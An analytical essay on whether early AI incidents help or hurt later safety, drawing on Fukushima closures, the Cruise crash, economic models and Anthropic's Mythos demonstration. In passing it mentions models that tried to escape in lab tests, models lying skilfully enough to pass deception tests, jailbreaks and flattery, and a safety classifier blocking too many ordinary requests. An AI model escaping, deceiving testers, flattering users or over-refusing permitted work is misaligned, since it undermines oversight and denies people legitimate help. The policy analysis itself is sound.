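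If a criminal used an AI model to attack a hospital, a government might respond by letting only a few approved people use the most capable systems. This would make misuse harder, but fewer outsiders could test those systems and notice if one began to deceive its developer.

On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI will give any clear warnings. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as an animal a tenth of the way to being human would not get a tenth of the way to the moon. The models that tried to escape in laboratory tests did so only some of the time and in artificial situations, and they may have been playing a role. Developers also have reasons to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect experts to keep disagreeing about what any single observation means.

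A clear disaster could still teach people the opposite of what the website argues. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping him, its developer could say that the model had been too stupid to see through the trick and that the answer was a more intelligent one. The attention a disaster draws can also make a technical question political. The website suggests that governments may now find it harder to restrict dangerous virus research than before COVID-19, because the subject has become so partisan.

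Early systems can mislead experts too. If testers catch a weak model's clumsy lies every time, they may conclude that their tests detect all lying, when the tests detect only clumsy lying. They will then trust a later model that passes, even if it passed only because it lies more skillfully.

Some lessons from weak systems last, however. Jailbreaks and flattery have troubled several generations of models, so engineers who studied them in early chatbots learned something still useful years later. Some people interested in AI safety value small accidents mainly for such lessons. They compare these accidents to plane crashes, which give investigators a real failure to study regardless of how the public reacts. The comparison works best when investigators can find the cause, which they often can't with AI. But even an unexplained failure may show that a test missed something or that a company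 couldn't shut a system down quickly.

### The nuclear plants that closed after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Over the next fourteen months Japan shut down all its other reactors. Germany, where a comparable tsunami is hardly possible, closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months. Economists have estimated that these closures killed many people.

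After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan closed its nuclear plants, and power companies replaced their output with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held just over a quarter of the population. The economists concluded that closing the plants had killed more people than the accident.

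The comparison depends on which deaths are attributed to the accident. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, but Fukushima prefecture has recognised more than 2,000 people who died from the after-effects of the disaster, many of them elderly evacuees. The estimate of deaths from cold is also indirect, because it combines the effect of prices on electricity use with the effect of cold on death rates. Fuel prices and the value of the yen were changing in the same years. Help with heating bills might also have saved many of the people who died from cold, without restarting a reactor. Still, Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found a similar danger in summer. They report in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023) that government campaigns to save electricity after the closures led to more deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

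In Germany the harm came mostly from pollution. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how each power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered their estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, which they still thought far exceeded the benefits of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste.

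Fukushima was not the only cause of the closures. Germany had decided around 2000 to give up nuclear power, and its government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. The closures may also have strengthened support for wind and solar power, a benefit that is hard to measure. Nobody knows the chance of a very large accident well enough to say exactly what avoiding it is worth. But these factors would have to make up for a large gap between the closures' costs and benefits, and people were dying from the pollution every year.

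These deaths were also much harder to see than the accident, since no doctor could tell which patients had died because a reactor closed. Similarly, if a government banned AI from hospitals after a model gave several patients the wrong drug, the victims could be identified, but not the patients whose cancer a model would have caught earlier.

People who expect superintelligence to be extremely dangerous will worry less about a ban that goes too far, since they see its harms as small compared with the catastrophe they want to avoid. But they still have a reason to care about which AI a government restricts, because a ban on hospital software would lead to deaths and do little to slow the most advanced research.

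### Who takes the lead after a setback

A setback to the leading developer helps its rivals, who may be less careful. In 2022 Bensinger thought the leader was Google's DeepMind, which he considered unusually willing to think about the risks of AI, though not nearly willing enough. He expected a randomly chosen replacement to be worse. He also worried that the countries that already cared most about safety would impose the strictest rules, which would slow careful researchers more than reckless ones. A government might also take over AI development after a disaster and handle it worse than the companies had.

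The argument about a new leader applies only when the current leader is more careful than its rivals. Suppose five developers score 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3 for care on a scale of 1 to 10. If the developer with 9 leads and then fails, the other four average 4.75, so a random successor will probably be much worse. If the developer with 3 leads, the others average 6.25, and its failure will probably improve matters. The lead in AI has also changed several times since 2022 without a disaster, so avoiding shocks would not have kept DeepMind in front.

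One real case is a driverless taxi accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She was seriously injured. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

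The lead passed to Waymo, a sister company of Google that had generally expanded more cautiously. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 by April 2025. The public did not turn against driverless taxis as a whole, at least not enough to stop them.

After Cruise failed, the rules changed less than the market did. One company was gone, but others that might repeat its mistakes could still enter. California passed a law in 2024 that lets police report traffic violations by driverless cars to the state, but it did not pass a bill that would have let cities restrict the cars. In 2025 the federal government loosened its requirements for reporting crashes. That June, Tesla, which publishes less information about its crashes than Waymo does, started a small taxi service in Texas.

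The outcome was good largely because Cruise lost its permits for reasons connected with safety and honesty, so Waymo could gain by doing better on both. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon created the opposite incentive, since the company lost business for keeping limits on the use of its models, and a rival could gain by accepting fewer. A bankruptcy caused by a rise in interest rates would favour whichever company had the most cash, regardless of how careful it had been.

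Customers can also move to models without effective safeguards. If an incident leads developers to block too many ordinary requests, as Anthropic's new classifier sometimes did after the June 2026 shutdown, a frustrated user can download an open model and strip out its restrictions. Even a few criminals with a capable model could do a lot of damage, and no developer could monitor them or cut them off.

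### Warnings that come too soon

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, presents this as a general pattern. The most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI first, before the technology justifies it, and others correctly dismiss it. When the technology improves, the concern is harder to raise again because people have learned not to take it seriously.

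OpenAI had a similar experience with its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 it withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce convincing fake news and spam. Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did very little harm, and it was reasonable to wait for evidence between stages. But people still bring up GPT-2 when a developer calls a new model too dangerous to publish.

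By the middle of 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement that compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who shared their concern worried that the warnings had gained support too soon. If no catastrophe had happened by 2028, the warnings might look silly just as the real danger was approaching, and the politicians who had backed them would be embarrassed. Others replied that AI would keep making impressive progress, so people would take the subject more seriously even without a catastrophe. So far the second group has been closer to the truth. In 2026 the US government began restricting new models over dangers that it had mostly only discussed in 2023.

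Research is mixed on whether false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast less than two months later. Dillon's *Close encounters* recounts Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's finding that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in what people decided to do about Fran. Tornado research, however, found a larger effect. About three quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms when Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied them in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They estimated that tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

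One possible explanation is that people forgive a single false alarm but not a long series of them. Another is that people could see from the forecasts that Bertha was a real hurricane that had hit somewhere else, whereas a false tornado warning may leave nothing to see. If the second explanation is right, a warning about AI should lose less credibility when others can check the danger. "This model can find flaws in bank software" is easier to confirm than "this model may be plotting against us", and it will stay more credible if nothing bad happens for a few years.

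### Developers that learn to say less

An early setback can also lead developers to disclose less about their models, as Mowshowitz feared after the June 2026 shutdown. David Sacks had used Anthropic's warnings about Mythos to defend the shutdown order, so a rival might describe its next model's abilities more modestly. It might even avoid testing for abilities that would alarm officials, because it could not then be accused of hiding the results.

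It is hard to know whether any AI developer has done this, but something like it may have happened in social media. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. In 2025 current and former employees of Meta, as the company is now called, told Congress that after the leak its lawyers had begun to screen research on children's safety in virtual reality and had sometimes blocked it. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on related subjects since 2022.

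Developers can also remove a warning sign without investigating what causes it. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that after Lemoine's claims, the leading companies trained their models to stop saying they were conscious. The companies had a decent reason, since the models may never have been conscious and false claims could mislead vulnerable users. But the training did not establish whether the models were conscious, and it made their later denials worthless as evidence.

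Cruise's experience suggests that hiding details of an accident is risky. The company showed officials a video of the accident, but its staff did not point out that the car had dragged the woman, and it left the dragging out of an early report to federal regulators. Cruise lost its permits within a month and later paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over that report. Other companies could see that the cover-up had made the damage to Cruise much worse.

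However, Cruise got caught because a camera had recorded what happened. There is no such record of a dangerous ability that a developer does not look for. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who reveal dangers. The law should make some secrets harder to keep, but if a developer never tests for an ability, its employees have no test result to report.

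### Which dangers get worse the earlier the event comes

False reassurance is a greater danger early on, because weak systems usually fail without doing much harm. Learning the wrong lesson is also a greater danger, because an early system has less in common with later ones, fewer people understand it, and a hasty rule has more years to become entrenched. An incident caused by a more capable AI might be harder to dismiss and more like the danger people need to prepare for, but it might also leave too little time to respond.

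An alarm threatens credibility most when it comes well before the danger but recently enough that people still remember it. If people forget false alarms about as fast as they forget floods, a mistaken warning in 2026 would still do some harm in 2031 but very little in 2040, though repeated warnings would keep the memory fresh.

Overreacting to an early incident does less immediate harm than overreacting to a late one, but it could do more harm in the long run. Japan's nuclear closures did so much harm because the country had relied on nuclear power for more than a quarter of its electricity. If a government bans a use of AI before anyone depends on it, the ban won't leave people without heat or force hospitals to close. But few people will campaign to lift it, so it could last long enough to prevent far more good than a late ban that voters soon forced the government to reverse.

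The other two dangers depend much less on the date. Whether a new leader is better or worse than the old one depends on who was in second place and why the old one failed. Developers may hide what their models can do, depending on what happens to those that speak openly. A company that loses its best product after reporting a dangerous ability will be slower to report the next one, whether in 2026 or 2036.

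## Working out when earlier is better

A small calculation weighs the lesser harm of an early incident against the longer time people have to forget it. The numbers are invented, so the totals are useful only for seeing what changes the answer.

Suppose a country suffers two AI incidents. The first costs 1 in year 0 (say, $1 billion) and half as much again for each year it comes later, because dependence on AI keeps growing. In year *t* it therefore costs 1 × 1.5^t. The second comes in year 6. Lessons from the first can cut the second loss by 50%, but people forget about 18% of them each year. The total is:

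*Total loss = 1.5^t + second loss × (1 − 50% × exp(−0.2 × (6 − t)))*

The "exp" term is the share of the lessons that people still remember in year 6. It is 67% if the first incident happened two years earlier and 30% if it happened six years earlier.

If the second incident repeats the first, the country loses 1.5^6, or about 11.4, before counting any lessons learned. A first incident in year 0 causes a loss of 1, and what people remember of it cuts the second loss by 15%, to 9.7, for a total of 10.7. A first incident in year 4 causes a loss of 5.1. Its lessons are fresher and cut the second loss by 34%, to 7.6, but the total is 12.6. With no first incident, the total is 11.4.

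In this example, an early first incident is much better than a late one, but only 0.7 better than none. A first incident in year 3 would be worse than none, with a total of 11.6. The comparison also assumes that the second incident is certain. If its probability were below about 58%, the country would do better on average without the early one.

### When the second incident is much worse

Now suppose the second incident causes a loss of 100, perhaps because criminals use AI to shut down the power grid for weeks. The total loss is 85.9 with a first incident in year 0, 71.5 with one in year 4, and 100 with none. The year 4 incident does about 4 more damage than the year 0 incident, but it prevents about 18 more in year 6 because its lessons are fresher. With the other numbers unchanged, a first incident in year 4 leads to a lower total than one in year 0 once the second loss exceeds 22, about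 twice the loss from a repeat.

If people forget nothing, the early warning is again better, with 51.0 against 55.1 for the later one. The later warning is better as long as forgetting is faster than about 2% a year. A law might last that well, but the rise in flood insurance that Gallagher measured faded much faster.

The more an incident teaches, the stronger the case that it is better early than never, but the weaker the case that it is better early than late, unless people forget its lessons slowly. With the invented numbers, moving the first incident a year earlier makes it a third less harmful and its lessons 18% weaker. The move is worthwhile only if those lessons prevent less than about 1.8 times the harm the incident causes. But for the incident to be better than none, they must prevent more harm than it causes.

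The finding that a later warning is better also depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the lessons work as well against a huge loss as against a small one. Experience with floods suggests they don't, because defences built after one flood often fail in a far larger one. If the lessons cut the loss of 100 by at most 10% instead of 50%, the totals are 98.0 for a warning in year 0, 98.4 for one in year 4 and 100 for no warning, so the early warning is slightly better.

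The other assumption is that the huge loss is certain. If its chance is 20%, the average totals are 18.0, 18.4 and 20. If its chance is 5%, they are 5.2, 8.4 and 5.0, and the country is better off with no first incident. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely therefore has little reason to welcome a warning, early or late.

### Three complications

Suppose the country needs four years to put the lessons into practice and makes steady progress, so that it has half the protection after two years. An incident in year 4 then comes too late to help much. With a second loss of 100, the total for year 4 rises from 71.5 to 88.3, while the total for year 0 stays at 85.9. Year 2 is now the best date, with a total of 79.8, because it leaves just enough time to finish preparing and little time to forget the lessons.

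An early AI system may also only partly resemble the later one. Suppose lessons lose a tenth of their original relevance each year as new models replace old ones. By year 6, a lesson from year 0 is 40% relevant and one from year 4 is 80% relevant. The totals become 95.0 for the early incident and 78.2 for the later one. People may remember precisely how a system failed even though that system is now obsolete. The later incident therefore still has the lower total when nothing is forgotten, at 65.1 compared with 81.0.

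Businesses face a similar problem when they decide whether to try out AI that they will soon replace. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models a company's decision to adopt AI, concludes that a small trial makes sense when the company gains abilities that will still be useful after it changes models. Learning to check an AI's work might meet this condition, but learning one model's quirks would not. Lessons from setbacks should meet it more often than lessons about harm.

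A bad reaction to the first incident can make the second loss larger. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the country responds with a harmful rule, which stays in force and raises the second loss by 20%. The average loss is then 96.5 if the first incident happens in year 0 and 87.6 if it happens in year 4, compared with 100 if it never happens. If the chance of a bad reaction rises above about 40%, an incident in year 0 does more harm than good.

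The table gives the totals for each complication added separately to the original calculation. With no first incident, the totals are 11.4 and 100.

| | Second loss 11.4: first in year 0 | Second loss 11.4: first in year 4 | Second loss 100: first in year 0 | Second loss 100: first in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 10.7 | 12.6 | 85.9 | 71.5 |
| No forgetting | 6.7 | 10.8 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
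| Preparation takes four years | 10.7 | 14.5 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Partial resemblance | 11.7 | 13.4 | 95.0 | 78.2 |
| 30% chance of a bad reaction | 11.9 | 14.5 | 96.5 | 87.6 |

When the second loss is 11.4, either partial resemblance or a possible bad reaction is enough to make an early incident worse than none. If all three complications apply at once and the second loss is 100, the total is 102.8 for an incident in year 0 and 101.7 for one in year 4. Even the best date, year 2, gives 98.8, which is only slightly better than having no warning.

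Lessons can also go unused. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a winner-takes-all race between two developers in which this happens. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100, and the system costs 10 to build and has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each developer loses *D*. The winner expects 50 − 10 − 0.5*D*. The loser expects −0.5*D*, because the catastrophe hits both, so winning is better than losing by 40 whatever the value of *D*.

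A warning that raises both developers' estimate of *D* from 100 to 1,000 therefore does not change the pressure to be first. In the invented calculation, the lessons would cut the second loss by 0%, so a first incident on any date would only add its own loss. This holds only if the catastrophe would hit both developers equally.

### Whether time or use reveals the harm

Economists have studied the related question of how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Two well-known answers conflict, mainly because they differ on how people find out about the harm.

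Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot go back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's abilities. People learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The speed of adoption has no effect on what they learn.

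Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In one example, the chance of a disaster is 20% at the start, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 13% after ten quiet years and 3% after forty. The example also assumes that half the industries that have switched cannot go back, and that the damage is one to five times what an industry produces. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

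If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly because the technology's damage would also grow faster, and most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a few years' delay loses little. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

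More than half the American businesses in Ramp's data were paying for some AI by April 2026, which looks far ahead of either schedule. This could be because companies bear only part of the damage they risk, which in the model makes them adopt too fast. The example's numbers could also be wrong, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the true values.

Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) changes the assumption about learning. In his model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If they see harm in the first of two periods, they stop using AI in the second, provided they still can.

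Suppose, for example, that AI is worth 1 in each period if everyone uses it, but there is a 35% chance that it also does 3 of damage. If people cannot learn, nobody should use it, because the average result is a loss of 0.05 per period. The table gives the average result over both periods when people can learn, with no discount for the future.

| Use in the first period | If people can stop | If people cannot stop |
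|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Full | 0.60 | −0.10 |

If people can stop, they should try AI everywhere at once. They expect to lose 0.05 in the first period, but they then know for certain whether AI is harmful and can keep it only if it is safe. If they cannot stop, full use would trap them with the technology even if it proved harmful. Half use is then the best of the three choices because it gives them an even chance of noticing any harm while leaving half the economy free of it.

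Gans's general results follow the same pattern. When adoption is reversible and people learn through use, learning is a reason to adopt AI faster. When adoption is irreversible, someone who expects AI to be worthwhile should slow down, while someone who is mildly pessimistic should try a little of it to see whether it is worthwhile. If laboratories could discover the harms without anyone using AI, learning would be no reason to speed up, and irreversibility would again favour delay.

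The disagreement is partly about which harms each model fits. A laboratory can test whether an AI model writes working attack code, but it can hardly test whether students will stop learning to write, because that depends on how teachers, parents and employers respond over several years. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarises Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans's assumption seems more realistic for harms of this kind, when people can still switch the AI off.

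Neither model fully answers the question about early incidents. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster reveals the danger conclusively, so there is no second incident that people could be better prepared for. Their result does support the claim that early incidents do less harm, since fewer industries get stuck with the new technology if the disaster comes when few have switched to it.

Gans's first period is closer to an unusually good warning shot. When people notice the harm, they understand it perfectly and respond at once. By the second period they have forgotten nothing, and the AI hasn't changed. An early setback also comes out better in the invented calculation if people forget nothing and the later AI fully resembles the earlier one. Gans's case for speed would be weaker if AI changed so much between the periods that learning to use it safely in the first helped little in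 the second.

Gans's conclusion is also about using AI sooner, which is different from wanting an accident. In another work, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments that could reveal harms while there is still time to limit the damage.

### Newer models

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledged that early use might help people learn and left the question for later work. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. A company can learn about a technology's dangers by expanding it or by letting time pass, and some side effects become visible only after it has done both. In the paper, expansion is irreversible, the government may not know what the company has learned, and the company may care too little about harm to others.

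They prove that the government's safest policy is a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which it adjusts as news arrives. Of the policies they consider, this one guarantees the best worst-case result, however the company learns. Following the policy also remains in the government's interest later, so companies have reason to expect that it will. If a small accident shows that a system is dangerous, the government tightens the cap while the system is still small.

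This is probably the most useful policy idea in these models for someone who wants to learn early with little harm. But the proof does not show where the cap should be. It also assumes that the government interprets news correctly, which rules out the bad reactions that make early incidents risky. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower expansion gives more time to develop protections, such as safety research, as well as to learn.

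Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) comes closest to addressing the timing question directly. His scenario covers the 18 months in which a developer goes from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In this scenario, there is a 75% chance that people lose control of AI for good if the developer never pauses. The developer can pause once, for a year, and move its computing power from building stronger models to safety research. He asks when it should pause.

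| Safety research on the strongest models | Knowledge that stays useful throughout | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause is at the start | Risk if the pause is at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

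A later pause helps noticeably only when early knowledge becomes outdated and stronger models also make research more productive. Even then, it lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than an earlier pause does. In the invented calculation, forgetting alone gave the later warning a large advantage.

The results differ mainly because the danger comes at different times. The invented calculation puts the whole second loss in year 6, so lessons don't help until then. In Li Gan's scenario, a catastrophe could happen in any month, so early knowledge starts to protect people at once. Early lessons are therefore more useful if AI causes a steady series of incidents, while fresh lessons are more useful if it causes one huge incident after a long quiet period.

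Li Gan also calculates the effect of a developer stopping for a year in which nobody learns anything, as might happen in a setback. A year's stop at the start lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points, because the developer's computing power keeps growing during the stop and the developer later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. A stop that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because a dangerous model stays in use throughout the extra year.

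This result somewhat supports the view that a setback is better early, even if nobody learns from it. But it assumes that moving faster afterwards does not make each step more dangerous, which many people who worry about a sudden catch-up would dispute. A bankrupt developer might also be unable to buy more computers during the stop, in which case it would not move any faster after resuming.

### Which numbers decide the answer

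The table lists the quantities that decide the matter in the invented calculation and what researchers know about them.

| Quantity | Effect of a higher value | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the first incident's cost | Favours early over late | Adoption and spending, but little about work that cannot be moved |
| Size and chance of the second loss | Favours late over early, and either over never | Rough estimates for a market crash, and only guesses for AI disasters |
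| How much the lessons reduce the loss | Favours late over early, and either over never | Some evidence from floods, none from pairs of AI incidents |
| Speed of forgetting | Usually favours late over early | Measured for flood insurance |
| Time needed to prepare | Favours early over late | Known for particular reforms, from weeks to decades |
| Speed at which lessons become irrelevant | Favours late over early | Not measured |
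| Chance of a bad reaction | Favours never | Individual cases and personal guesses |

For setbacks, the quantities that matter most are the ones measured best. Surveys and payment records can show how quickly businesses come to rely on AI, and the second loss is likely to resemble the first. If the same outage would happen again, an early one works out better in the calculation than a late one under every complication. The comparison between an early outage and none at all is much closer, and it depends on how likely a second outage is.

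For severe harm, whether earlier is better depends mostly on quantities that nobody has measured. Li Gan points out that researchers have no figure for how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and his scenario relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists research questions, including how a warning shot could lead to useful changes, which it proposes to study through historical cases.

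Researchers could measure some of the missing numbers without waiting for a disaster. To estimate how quickly firms forget, they could check every few months how many of those that arranged a backup after the June 2026 shutdown still had one that worked. They could also take the safety tests that developers wrote after one model's failures, run them on each later model, and count how many new failures they catch. If that number fell steeply from one model to the next, it would mean that lessons from early systems go out of date quickly, which would weaken the case for hoping for an early warning.

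## Whether the lessons can be had without an incident

People can also learn about a danger from a test, drill or demonstration that hurts nobody. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that people tend not to act without a warning shot. Yet in its own example, someone ignores the risks of an unhealthy lifestyle until a routine blood test gives an alarming result. That result is enough to change the person's habits without a heart attack.

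If AI policy has an equivalent of the blood test, an early incident is less welcome, because only lessons that people could not have learned in a less harmful way count in its favour. In the invented calculation with a second loss of 11.4, an incident in year 0 causes a loss of 1 and its lessons prevent a loss of about 1.7. If drills had already taught half of those lessons, the incident would prevent a loss of less than 0.9, and the country would be better off without it. An incident that was coming anyway would still do less damage in year 0 than in year 4. Drills therefore weaken the claim that an early incident is better than none much more than the claim that it is better than a late one.

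### Releasing AI in stages

AI developers have relied mostly on staged release. OpenAI explained the reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. It used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan for AGI without experience of real systems. Releasing a series of gradually stronger systems would let people see the benefits and problems of each, and would give governments time to write rules. People could work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low" and would face fewer situations with only one chance to get things right.

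The case for deploying AI gradually rests on the same reasoning as the argument for early incidents, but it doesn't involve wishing for one. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, gradual change and real systems to study would help with both the technical problem of controlling AI and political problems such as unemployment.

But releasing a system also changes the situation people are trying to learn about. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Google, which had been holding back similar chatbots, announced its own in February 2023, and Microsoft's chief executive said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". The release was meant to give society time to adapt, but it used up some of that time by making people rely on AI sooner and rivals hurry. OpenAI's plan listed "accelerating an unsafe race"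 among the dangers that might make it change course, but did not explain how the company would recognise when that point had come.

OpenAI might reply that its rivals would have released chatbots soon anyway, and that governments would have learned even later if the systems had been kept secret. This is plausible, but it supports early releases more than frequent ones. Society can learn from a release only if people have time to respond before the next one, and leading AI developers now release major models weeks apart.

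In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, OpenAI kept the principle but accepted that some future models might be too risky for the public and suitable only for trusted users. It explained that it had been so cautious with GPT-2 because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expected steady progress, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that this view suits the company's commercial strategy. The view may still be right, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep releasing models even if the evidence turns against the view.

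Later that year, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described two schools of thought, only one of which held that society would have a chance to adapt to AI as it did to the printing press. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, still wanted everyone to have access to advanced AI, but they also called for an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when safety work needed to catch up. They expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If that brings new models out faster, society will learn less from each stage, and staged release will depend on coordinated slowing that no institution can yet impose.

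### The demonstration of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

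Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before criminals had a similar model.

Outsiders could check much of what Anthropic said. It publicly described some flaws after the software's makers had fixed them. For many others it published a cryptographic fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets Anthropic prove later that it knew about the problem. The British government's AI Security Institute also ran its own tests. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports that the newest models completed both of the institute's harder simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had done. Nobody was defending those networks, so the tests did not show that a model could break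 into a well-protected bank.

Governments reacted before any large attack. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* reports that on 20 March the White House had published a plan to leave AI companies largely free of regulation. Three days after Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in financial executives to discuss the threat to banks.

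Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that the company might now be able to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Insurance Journal, 2026). By July, Bailey's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) could list a joint statement telling financial firms what to do, detailed guidance from an industry group and plans for harder tests. He also wrote that people seemed to have used such models mainly for defence so far.

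### How much Mythos explains

The American response nearly failed. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing after speaking to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director with reviving the order. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles did not usually deal with AI but had been receptive to Bessent's worries about Mythos and the financial sector.

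On 2 June, Trump signed the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It does not mention Mythos, but nearly all of it concerns computer security. Its voluntary testing scheme gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

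*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the order to Mythos but argues that the model changed the administration's approach very little. An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days' access, and most major developers had already agreed to let the government test their models.

Other explanations for the order don't depend on Mythos. An article in The Verge, summarised in The Week's *AI*, also points to new rules in other countries and to Sacks's departure as White House AI adviser in March. GZERO Media notes that AI was becoming unpopular with voters, and Kahn (2026) adds in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulation.

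These pressures help explain why the White House was willing to act. They explain less well why it acted on hacking, when voters worried more about jobs and electricity bills, or why Bessent summoned the bankers within three days. Mythos probably determined the order's subject and timing, while lobbying determined how little it required. As many disasters do, the demonstration revived a proposal that officials already had. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results and that Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

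In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei uses Collingridge's dilemma to explain why Anthropic had earlier asked only for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He believes this reason no longer holds after Anthropic's Mythos model, and he now wants compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block unsafe ones, as with aircraft. Amodei is not an impartial judge of his own company's model. But if he is even partly right, society learned about a danger without a disaster and while it could still respond.

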